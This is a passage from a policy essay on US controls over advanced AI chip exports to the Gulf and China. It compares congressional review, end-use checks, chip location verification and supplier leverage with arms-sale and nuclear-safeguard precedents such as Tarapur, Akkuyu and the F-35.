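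According to Faisal, the December version bans sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, for at least 18 months. Other advanced chips would go through the 30-day review. That could still permit the H200 sales that President Trump allowed, and it fits Banks's description of the measure as writing the President's own restrictions into law. The December version also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Reports on it do not mention the exemption for trusted American operators.

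If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be about four times as large after the ban's eighteen months. When the ban ends, the GB300 will be an older product, and Congress will have to decide whether the same ban should cover its successors.

### Testing the arguments against arms sales

Supporters want Congress to have a say before a President trades away an advantage in computing power. The record on arms sales suggests, however, that a 30-day review would rarely stop a President who wanted the sale. President Trump announced the H200 sales, so he would almost certainly veto a resolution against them. The 42 to 2 committee vote is a better sign for supporters than the party-line votes of 2019, because overriding a veto takes votes from both parties. But the majority against the 1986 arms sale was nearly as broad, and Reagan still persuaded enough senators to save it.

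Congressional review would be useful mainly for the information it produces. BIS would have to give two committees the customer's name, the licence conditions and the analysis behind its certifications. Congress receives nothing comparable for most chip licences today. But the bill as introduced does not require BIS to publish any of this, while the Pentagon publishes notices of major government arms sales with the quantity and estimated price. Outside experts could therefore contribute much less to a debate about a chip deal than to one about an arms sale.

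The 18-month ban is probably the strongest part of the measure. It resembles the 2019 law that barred F-35s for Turkey, which Congress also put into the annual defence act. That law still binds a President who wants to sell the aircraft. A ban is stronger than a review because the President has to persuade Congress to change the law, rather than Congress having to defeat the President to stop a sale. The defence act also suits the ban because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. When President Trump vetoed the act in December 2020, both chambers overrode him within days.

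Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence act without the chip measures, because he thinks they would damage the American AI chip industry. The history of arms sales gives this argument only limited support, since the United States has reviewed such sales for half a century and is still the world's largest arms exporter. The immediate loss in China would also be limited, since Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue there. But Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, some of which the bill's memory test might cover.

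Delay is a more convincing objection, but only if informal holds become common. At current growth rates, world compute would grow by about 8 per cent during a one-month delay and by 160 per cent during a one-year hold like the one on munitions in 2018 and 2019. Delay could ruin a deal with a partner in the Gulf, though many supporters would welcome it for sales to China.

The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced is also weak because it sets no minimum size, so a single server would require the full set of certifications. Under the arms thresholds, a sale of major equipment to most countries goes to Congress only if it is worth at least $14 million, which would buy about 560 H100s. Committees that received hundreds of small cases might easily miss an important one.

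### A review for Gulf deals

If Congress had applied the arms sale thresholds to chip exports to partners, the approvals for G42 and Humain would have qualified for congressional review. At the GB300 prices assumed earlier, 35,000 chips cost between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion, many times the $50 million threshold for ordinary defence articles. Members would have seen the security conditions before BIS granted the approvals, and committee leaders could have used a hold to ask for a limit on training or a published text.

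Congress already has a little-used way to challenge part of the Gulf policy, the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by joint resolution, and the July 2026 exemption for the UAE is a regulation. The President could veto this resolution too. The Act does not apply to individual licences, so an administration that expected Congress to object could approve the same chips one licence at a time.

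A new review for Gulf deals would work best if it copied the nuclear rule on exemptions. Congress could let a large chip deal take effect after 30 days if the deal included all the standard security terms, and require a vote of approval if any were missing. Most buyers would then face only a short delay. An administration that wanted to drop inspections for a favoured partner would have to win majorities in both chambers, which no administration has had to do for the Saudi nuclear agreement.

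## Checking end use after delivery

Congress reviews arms sales and nuclear agreements before delivery. After delivery, inspectors check whether the buyer is keeping its promises. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and American officials check on weapons and chips. All three systems are better at establishing where goods are than how the buyer uses them. This is a bigger problem for chips, because a buyer can break the terms of a deal without moving the chips.

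### Accounting for nuclear material

IAEA safeguards work much like an audit. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and regularly takes stock of what is there. Inspectors compare these records with the reports the government sends to the IAEA, and make measurements of their own. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

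At a nuclear power station, inspectors check end use mostly by counting fuel assemblies, which have serial numbers and spend several years in the reactor. Between visits, the inspectors rely on seals and on cameras pointed at places such as the storage pool. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so.

At a reprocessing plant, workers dissolve the fuel in acid, so inspectors have to measure volumes and concentrations instead of counting items. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the yearly balance has a measurement error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only when it is at least about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kilograms. More frequent stocktaking reduces this figure, but large plants still need cameras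 and seals to make up for the uncertainty.

The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure is higher than the about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses in manufacture. The 264 kilograms in the example would be 33 significant quantities.

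The IAEA also sets target times for detecting a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The target is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA uses these targets to plan inspections, and adjusts how often it visits according to what it knows about the country.

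Chips are more like fuel assemblies than dissolved plutonium because each one can be identified individually. A count therefore has no measurement error, and an honest owner's records should match it exactly once the owner has explained any repairs and disposals.

### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The Pentagon's monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. For most items, American military staff at the embassy make routine checks, often while visiting a base for another reason. More sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles and some night-vision devices, get enhanced checks, in which staff inspect how the buyer stores them and compare serial numbers with the delivery records, usually once a year.

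The war in Ukraine showed how hard end-use checks can be. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that serial-number checks were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion of sensitive weapons that required them. American staff could not safely visit the front, so the Pentagon gave Ukrainian forces scanners to record the numbers themselves. The Pentagon could not confirm where the weapons with overdue checks were, though this is not evidence that they were stolen.

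The State Department's programme, Blue Lantern, covers commercial arms exports. Before or after a shipment, embassy staff may confirm that the buyer exists, ask whether it ordered the goods, and visit the site where it keeps them. The department receives tens of thousands of licence applications a year but completes only a few hundred checks. In many years, a fifth or more of the checks have ended unfavourably, for example because a company refused to cooperate or the goods were missing. That rate doesn't apply to arms exports in general, since officials choose cases that look suspicious.

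Neither programme checks systematically how buyers use the weapons. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to verify that recipients used equipment for its intended purpose. Its review came after Guatemalan forces had used jeeps donated by the Pentagon to intimidate American embassy staff and a United Nations-backed anti-corruption commission. An inspector could have accounted for every jeep without detecting this misuse. In another 2022 report, GAO found that the State Department could not show it had investigated possible unauthorised use of American weapons by Saudi Arabia or the UAE in Yemen.

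### BIS officers and Nvidia's tracking software

BIS checks on chips resemble Blue Lantern. An official visits the foreign company, asks to see the goods, and compares them with the licence or shipping records. In the early 2020s, BIS completed somewhat more than 1,000 of these checks a year. It had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, who also had to check on machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else under the EAR. BIS can add reporting duties to a licence, as it did for G42 and Humain, but it still needs someone to check whether the reports are true.

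The smuggling cases show how much a system like this can miss. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists allegations from recent prosecutions, including exports and attempted exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips and the diversion of $510 million in servers. At $25,000 each, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said publicly that there was no evidence of diversion, but according to Faisal, he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

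Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software lets a customer prove the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. It has not announced when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

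This could give BIS far more information than its officers can collect in person. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking, and some of its past partners are under suspicion. According to Reuters, American officials suspect one of them, Megaspeed, of helping China obtain restricted chips. Records kept for audits are also less useful than automatic reports, because BIS looks at them only if it suspects a company or picks one at random.

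### How a location check works

A chip can prove its location by answering a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip's distance d from the server cannot be more than:

d = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

If a server in Abu Dhabi messages a chip and receives a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 6,400 kilometres away, would take at least 64 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip appear farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

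Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell the UAE from China, but not one data centre from another in the same city. It might not even be enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

A smuggler with enough resources could also extract a chip's key and have another machine near the server respond in its place. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only with Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, so those reports wouldn't cover the older H100s and H200s in the smuggling cases.

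### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to have some system for checking every advanced data-centre chip exported from the United States. The version Congress published in 2025 gave the department 180 days to require location verification on the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not confirm this, but it is hard to call tracking infeasible now that the company plans to make it compulsory for some customers.

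The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March by 42 votes to 0, the tally given in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its sponsor then offered a similar text as an addition to the House defence bill in June (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The June text would let the department choose among several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
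- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks using a trusted server;
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The department could sensibly vary the method by region and company. At Stargate UAE, for example, the American operators could vouch for the chips they control. For chips that Humain owns and runs, the department should want audits or location checks. G42 is a harder case. If it becomes an American company, as BIS expects, it might qualify to vouch for its own chips, but the department would first have to accept that G42 controls them securely.

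Under the June text, the department would have to report to Congress on its preferred methods within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and put them into force within a year. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. BIS must decide in April, well before any of those deadlines, whether to extend G42's chip exemption. The department would also have two years to study stronger methods and two more to require them, so these might not apply until the end of 2030. At current growth rates, world compute would be about 45 times as large by then.

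Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises these deadlines and points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the Act's text supports both points. An operator that knew the date of an audit could borrow chips from another site or bring missing ones back, since even a thousand GB300s would fit on a few lorries.

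The June text is also weaker than the March one on reporting. The March text required the rules to make companies report to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, both this requirement and a register of each exported chip's location and current user are optional. These two measures matter more than the choice between pings and audits, because without prompt reports and a central list, BIS would still depend on each company to notice and disclose its own losses.

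The version in the annual defence policy act is still unpublished and may have different deadlines and reporting duties from the June text. Faisal says it requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

### Checking a site of 100,000 chips

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose that 1,000 chips, or 1 per cent, are missing from a site that should have 100,000. If an inspector picks one serial number at random from the export records, the chance that its chip is still there is 99 per cent. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all there is:

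P = (99,000 / 100,000) × (98,999 / 99,999) × … (n terms), or roughly 0.99ⁿ

An inspector needs to check at least 298 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If each check takes five minutes, three inspectors can finish in a little over eight hours.

Smaller losses take much more work to detect. The inspectors need to check 2,950 chips if only 100 are missing, and 95,000 if only one is missing. Sampling is a good way to detect a large diversion, but it can't prove that every chip is present.

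The result also depends on how the inspectors check the chips. They must choose the serial numbers to check from BIS's or Nvidia's records, because a sample of the chips in the building cannot include a missing one. They should read each chip's identity with their own equipment, since a thief could leave a dummy server in the rack. If the buyer has several sites, the inspectors should visit them on the same day, or request a signed electronic response from every chip at the same time, so that the buyer cannot show them the same chips twice.

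If 1 per cent of the chips are normally away for repair, a sample of 298 will include about three of them. The inspectors then need to see those chips at the repair shop, or see proof that they were destroyed. Counting every absent chip as missing would make an honest buyer fail almost every inspection, while accepting the buyer's word would let a dishonest one describe stolen chips as broken.

Physical and electronic checks work best together. Software can collect the reported locations of all 100,000 chips every day, which no team of inspectors could do. Inspectors can then physically check 298 chips to test whether those reports are accurate. If they find all 298 in their reported locations, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the reports were false.

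### What would be a significant quantity of compute?

For plutonium, a significant quantity is a fixed weight. For compute, it has to depend on time, because a small number of chips can do the same work as a large number if they run for longer. One possible standard is the number of chips that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations before the next inspection. At the 10¹⁵ useful operations a second assumed earlier for a GB300, that number is:

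N = 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × seconds between inspections)

The table shows the result for several intervals, along with the sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss that large at a site with 100,000 chips.

| Time between inspections | GB300s that could perform 10²⁶ operations | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 38,600 | 7 |
| 90 days | 12,900 | 22 |
| 1 year | 3,170 | 93 |
| 3 years | 1,060 | 282 |

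With yearly inspections, a significant quantity would therefore be about 3,200 GB300s. Detecting a loss of that size would be surprisingly easy, since inspectors would need to check fewer than 100 chips. But the standard should apply to a whole country rather than to each site. If a country had a million chips at ten sites, a buyer could reach that total by taking 320 from each. Inspectors would then need to check about 940 chips in total, which is still manageable.

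The standard would go out of date faster than the IAEA's, because better algorithms reduce the operations needed to train a model of a given ability. If they cut the requirement by two-thirds in a year, the significant quantity would fall from 3,200 chips to about 1,100. The governments would have to revise the standard regularly, and the buyer would probably resist each revision because it would mean more inspections.

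It also covers only training. Eight GB300s can run a model with a trillion weights, so someone might need only that many to hack with a downloaded model. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that eight chips were missing from the site, inspectors would have to check about 31,000, so no practical inventory system could guarantee catching such a small loss. Accounting can make it hard to steal enough chips for a large training run, but governments will need other ways to deal with people who misuse a few.

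### Counting chips or observing their work

A data centre could pass every inventory while a banned customer abroad used its chips remotely, or while its owner trained a model that broke the terms of the deal. The Guatemalan jeeps posed a similar problem, but misuse of a jeep is easier to detect because witnesses can see it on the street.

The November 2026 rule on remote access deals with the first problem by making data centres investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Whether a data centre needs a licence to serve a Chinese company can therefore depend on what that company runs. The customer could say it is running a recommender system but train a language model instead, and counting the chips would not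 reveal this.

An inspector could check how the chips are being used in several ways. The least intrusive is to meter the chip-hours and electricity that each customer uses. A more intrusive way is to watch the traffic between chips, because ordinary training produces large, regular exchanges that most other work does not. This evidence is becoming less reliable, since reinforcement learning looks partly like inference and the DiLoCo training method makes the exchanges rarer. The most thorough way is to have the developer save copies of the model's weights during training, along with the data it used. The inspector can then repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it produces the next saved copy.

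The last method could provide strong evidence about a particular model, but it would give the inspector almost everything of value in it. A Gulf company would worry that American inspectors might pass its methods to American competitors, and an American developer would have the same worry about foreign inspectors. A hospital or ministry would object to anyone reading its records, and could use confidential computing to keep them from the inspector.

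The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even location checks could make chips less secure. Buyers may share this fear. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and referred to American calls for tracking. The risk seems modest if the software only confirms a chip's identity and location, but larger if someone can use it to switch the chip off. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch. Monitoring workloads would be much more intrusive, because the software would need access to what the chip was processing.

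Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict over secrets. Companies that run centrifuge plants do not want outsiders to learn how their machines work, but inspectors need to check that nobody is making bomb material. In the early 1980s, several governments and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and look for signs of this, such as changes to the pipes, without studying the machines. A data centre could similarly run inspection software that reported only whether any training run had exceeded the agreed limit. But both sides would have to trust the software, and a capable state that controlled the building could try to feed it false information.

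For most customers, metering should be enough. The reporting threshold suggested earlier, a tenth of the chip-hours in a run of 10²⁶ operations, is about 2.8 million GB300-hours a year, or 320 chips running constantly. Customers below that level could keep their work private. Those above it would have to explain what they were doing, and inspectors could ask for training records if the explanation didn't fit the electricity use or traffic. The most serious privacy and commercial objections would then apply only to a fairly small number of companies, which are also the ones most able to train a dangerous model.

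## Keeping leverage through fuel, service and operation

If an inspection shows that a buyer has broken the terms of a deal, the supplier needs something to withhold. Reactors, fighter aircraft and data centres all need support after delivery, such as fuel, spare parts, software updates and trained staff. A supplier can also keep ownership of a facility or operate it. The supplier's leverage depends on how soon a cut-off would affect the buyer and whether anyone else could replace what was withheld.

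### Fuel for Tarapur

American companies built two reactors at Tarapur, India, which began commercial operation in 1969. The United States had promised in 1963 to supply their fuel for 30 years, according to ThePrint. But India did not meet the safeguards condition in the 1978 nonproliferation law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license more fuel shipments. President Carter authorised two more by executive order. The House voted to stop him, but a similar resolution failed in the Senate, 46 to 48, the Congressional Research Service reports. American nuclear exports to India ended after 1980.

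The Tarapur reactors kept running on the fuel they had. In a debate in India's upper house, a member said that the plant was working at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity and cited a statement by the prime minister that its fuel would last until 1984 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982).

India therefore had time to find another supplier. By late 1979 the United States had settled on France for that role, partly to keep the Soviet Union from gaining influence, according to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a conference paper on Carter's policy. In July 1982 Washington formally proposed that France supply the fuel while the rest of the 1963 agreement stayed in force.

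The United States had a good reason to help. India's foreign minister told parliament that India would have to end the agreement unless the United States found a way to save it. The two governments already disagreed about whether India could reprocess the used fuel and whether any controls would continue after 1993. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States would have had a weaker claim to control the plutonium in that fuel.

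Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, the summary of a legal brief from about 1984, argued for using the French deliveries as leverage while they lasted. The United States could get France to suspend them until India accepted the controls, but it would lose this option when the supply contract ended in 1993. Any fixed-term supply contract has this weakness, because the buyer has less to lose as the end approaches.

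France stopped supplying Tarapur in the mid-1990s, and China took over. In February 2001 Russia shipped fuel despite American objections, under an exception in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for shipments essential to safety, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. Russia stopped in 2004 under pressure from the group but agreed to resume in 2006, Nuclear Engineering International reports. By then one reactor had enough fuel for eight months and the other for 18, according to Rediff. The United States had changed its position, promising in July 2005 to encourage other countries to supply the plant.

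The American embargo on spare parts may have done more lasting damage. Business India (1993) blamed it for a cut in each reactor's rated output from 210 to 160 megawatts. Even so, the plant has outlasted the dispute, and both reactors returned to the grid in June after a long refurbishment, according to World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid* (2026).

India tried to make sure that nobody could do this to it again. It obtained a Russian government guarantee of fuel for the life of the reactors Russia was building there, according to Industrial Info Resources. In its 2008 agreement with the United States, it also secured American support for a strategic fuel reserve. Indian officials said this entitled India to stockpile enough fuel for the lifetime of the reactors, which would remove the leverage. The Bush administration called its fuel assurances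 political commitments that were not legally binding, and said they would lapse if the United States ended the agreement over an Indian nuclear test.

### Owning the plant at Akkuyu

Russia has much more control over Turkey's first nuclear power plant, at Akkuyu on the Mediterranean coast. Michalski (2025), in *Turkey’s nuclear power plant*, explains that Russia's state company Rosatom is financing and building the four reactors. It will own the plant, run it for 60 years and eventually dismantle it. Rosatom hoped to load fuel into the first reactor in December and deliver electricity in January or February, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026). The complete plant should meet about 10 per cent of Turkey's electricity demand.

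The 2010 agreement between Turkey and Russia on the Akkuyu plant does not require Russian fuel. However, *Turkey's Nuclear Power Plans and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Options* (Bilezikçi Pekar, 2014) found that a Rosatom subsidiary was then the only fuel supplier for Akkuyu's type of reactor. A rival could develop compatible fuel, but Ukraine took well over a decade to switch its older Russian-designed reactors to American fuel. Even if another supplier were available, Turkey could not easily switch on its own, because Rosatom controls the company that will buy Akkuyu's fuel.

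The return of used fuel matters more for proliferation. Akkuyu will discharge about 90 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing roughly 900 kilograms of plutonium. Unlike Iran, Turkey does not have to return its used fuel to Russia. The 2010 agreement allows Russia to reprocess the fuel only if the two governments agree separately. Russian ownership of the plant therefore does not determine where the plutonium will go.

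Ownership also makes Russia dependent on Turkey. For 15 years, Turkey must buy 70 per cent of the electricity from the first two reactors and 30 per cent from the other two, at 12.35 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the reactors run at 90 per cent of capacity, Turkey will pay about $2.3 billion a year, or $35 billion in total. Rosatom needs this income to recover construction costs of $24 billion to $25 billion, so shutting down the plant to punish Turkey would be very expensive for Russia.

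Western sanctions have strengthened Turkey's position. American banks froze money meant for the project, and Rosatom has struggled to buy Western turbines and control systems. In 2025 the Turkish and Russian presidents discussed funding construction with Turkey's payments for Russian gas. Michalski expects the finished plant to give Moscow another way to pressure Turkey, but thinks Moscow's present weakness could help Turkey negotiate lower gas prices. Turkey's energy minister has also stressed that the plant needs Turkish licences and must accept Turkish inspections, according to Middle East Forum's *Turkey Weighs Forcible Takeover of Russian-Built Nuclear Power Plant*.

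Turkey is considering suppliers besides Russia for its next nuclear plants. In November it signed an agreement with a Canadian company that includes a feasibility study for up to six Candu reactors, and it has held talks with South Korea and China. Candu reactors run on natural uranium, so Turkey would not need anyone to enrich the fuel.

### Supporting the F-35

An air force that owns F-35s and trains its own pilots still depends on the United States. Most operators draw spare parts from a shared pool that the Pentagon manages. A computer system tracks maintenance and orders parts, and American officials have said the aircraft can fly for about 30 days without connecting to it. The F-35 also needs data files that help it recognise enemy radars and missiles. Specialist laboratories, mostly in the United States, update these files as threats change.

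An air force cut off from the parts pool would probably struggle within months. GAO found that even the American F-35 fleet was ready to fly missions only about 55 per cent of the time in March 2023, partly because more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. An air force could take parts from grounded aircraft, but its usable fleet would shrink. An F-35 could still fly with old threat data, but its missions would be more dangerous. No other country could replace all this support. Israel is more independent than most buyers because it negotiated the right to add its own electronic systems and do more maintenance at home.

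The claim that Washington can disable an F-35 remotely has much less support. It spread in March 2025, after the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt said that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but he produced no technical evidence. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one exists. Foreign buyers cannot inspect all of the software, so they cannot completely rule one out. Washington has little need for one, however, because it can stop sending parts and data.

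A fleet can sometimes keep flying after its supplier withholds support. Iran kept some of its American F-14s flying for decades after the 1979 revolution by stripping other aircraft for parts, smuggling parts in and making its own. The F-35 would be harder to keep flying this way because it relies far more on software.

### What a data centre would lose

AI chips do not need anything like reactor fuel. They need electricity and cooling, which the host country normally provides. The table gives rough estimates of how soon a buyer would feel the loss of other kinds of support.

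| What the supplier withholds | When the buyer would feel it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement chips | Gradually, over years | Stored spares, repairs or smuggled chips |
| Firmware and drivers | Within months for security fixes, but perhaps not for years in existing work | Open-source software for some functions, but not for firmware that needs Nvidia's signature |
| Networking parts | Weeks or months after spares run out | Other makers' equipment between racks, but little inside an Nvidia rack |
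| Cloud software | Within minutes or days | Local or open-source software, after weeks or months of work |
| Frontier models | Immediately | Open-weight models that are a few months behind |
| American operators | Immediately, if they lock customers out | Local engineers, if they can get control of the machines |

Meta's experience suggests that a lack of replacement chips would take effect slowly. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, Meta would lose about 8 per cent of its chips a year if every fault destroyed one. The true figure is probably lower, because operators can reset or repair many faulty chips.

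If 8 per cent of its chips failed each year, a buyer with 35,000 GB300s would still have about 23,000 after five years. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 50 days instead of 33. Failures could rise as the chips age, but the buyer could also use spares. Losing access to new chips would affect a buyer sooner if it wanted to keep up with the frontier.

If the manufacturer withdrew support, installed firmware and drivers would normally keep working, but the buyer would lose security fixes and might have trouble running new kinds of models. Networking could become a problem sooner, because the 72 chips in a GB300 rack communicate through Nvidia's own switches. Other companies, including Chinese ones, sell equipment to connect the racks to each other, but a buyer that used Chinese equipment might break a promise to exclude it.

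Cutting off cloud services takes effect much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. Providers can cut off access to frontier models just as quickly, but customers have alternatives. When OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block access from China, Chinese AI companies immediately offered to move developers to their own models.

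Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer regularly renews a digital licence, which would create something like a need for fuel. Each licence would have to last less than 33 days to interrupt a run of 10²⁶ operations on 35,000 chips. But a stolen signing key or a failure at the manufacturer could endanger data centres around the world, and many buyers would refuse that risk. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

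### The case for American operation

The strongest argument for having American companies operate the data centres is that they can restrict a customer's access immediately, without recovering any chips. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. This was more precise than withholding spare parts, because Microsoft did not have to cut off its other Israeli customers. But the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

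IFP also argues that a chip sale brings in money once, whereas a cloud company earns continuing revenue from computing, software and applications. It adds that customers who use all three find it harder to switch to a Chinese supplier.

Some Gulf projects give American companies more of this control than others. Amazon will run the cloud system in its zone with Humain, much as Microsoft does in G42's buildings, but Humain will operate its separate Nvidia-equipped sites itself, according to Chavez. An American cut-off could therefore stop work at Microsoft's site almost at once, while Humain's own sites could continue for years.

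An American operator also provides less security against the host government than against an ordinary customer. The host controls the electricity and could seize the building. The operator's locks might protect its models without stopping local engineers from reusing the chips.

### Why buyers and suppliers may resist

Buyers know that dependence gives Washington power over them. IFP, which favours the cloud model, warns that most countries "want American technology, but not American dependency", and that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to deal with both Washington and Beijing. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product, after the United States imposed sanctions on its officials. Replacing hundreds of thousands of AI chips would be much harder, so American leverage will probably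 last for several years. But each time Washington cuts off a buyer, it gives others a reason to pay for an alternative, even a worse one.

American operation can also make it harder for Washington to order a shutdown. If American companies receive four-fifths of the chips in the UAE, as the preliminary understanding provides, a shutdown would deprive them of computing capacity and revenue, and their customers elsewhere could lose service. The companies would have good reason to lobby against it, and the UAE could threaten to cut off their electricity. Rosatom is in a similar position at Akkuyu, though a cloud company with data centres in many countries could move some of its work.

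American operation still seems the best safeguard against misuse by individual customers, and is much stronger than a threat to withhold parts or updates. Washington could limit the share of its compute that any American company places in one country, to avoid becoming too dependent on the host. It could also promise, as it did in the UAE's nuclear agreement, not to use its control for commercial advantage. A buyer that expected to be cut off only for a serious security breach would have less reason to look for another supplier.

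## Responding when a recipient breaks the terms

A supplier that discovers a violation has to decide whether to use its leverage. American law provides many penalties for misusing reactors, weapons and chips, but it leaves most of the decisions to the President and his officials. Over the past fifty years they have punished companies and individuals much more readily than allied governments. G42 and Humain are companies that allied governments control, so it is hard to predict how Washington would treat them.

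### What the law allows

| Response | What can trigger it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress (arms) | Information about a possible substantial violation | The President, who must report promptly |
| Ineligibility for further sales (arms) | Substantial misuse of American weapons | The President, or Congress by joint resolution |
| Halt to exports (nuclear) | A nuclear test, or a material breach of safeguards or of the agreement | The President, who can also waive the halt |
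| Return of supplies and end of cooperation (nuclear) | At least a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards | The executive branch |
| Licence revocation (chips) | BIS's own judgement | BIS |
| Entity listing (chips) | Activity contrary to American security or foreign policy | A committee of several departments |
| Fines (chips) | A breach of the EAR | BIS |
| Prosecution (chips) | A wilful breach | The Justice Department, then a court |

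The threshold for reporting an arms violation is low. Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to report to Congress when he learns that a substantial violation "may have occurred". Misusing a few weapons can count as substantial if the consequences are grave. A separate clause requires a report when a buyer passes weapons on without consent.

But arms deliveries continue after a report unless the President decides that the buyer has broken the terms or Congress passes a joint resolution, which he can veto. Even after finding a violation, he can allow cash sales and deliveries by certifying that a halt would significantly harm American security. Nuclear exports likewise stop only after the President finds a violation, and he can waive the halt unless Congress blocks the waiver by joint resolution.

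BIS can act more easily against a company. It can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, so that exporters need a licence to send it American goods. These licences are usually hard to get. The maximum civil fine for each violation is roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

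A seller can also be liable for diversion that it chose not to notice. In a June letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded Nvidia of BIS guidance that a seller who ignores unexplained "red flags" risks being treated as if it had known about the violation (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

### Turkey, Israel and Yemen

Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government had overthrown the island's president. American law already required a halt to military aid after a substantial violation, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger opposed a halt, and President Ford vetoed two bills that would have imposed one. Congress then forced him to accept a compromise, and an embargo began on 5 February 1975.

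That July, after the House refused to relax the embargo, Turkey shut down American operations at bases and listening posts that monitored the Soviet Union. Congress eased the embargo in October and repealed it in 1978. Turkish troops are still in Cyprus. The embargo also encouraged Turkey to build up its own arms industry, which made it less dependent on American suppliers.

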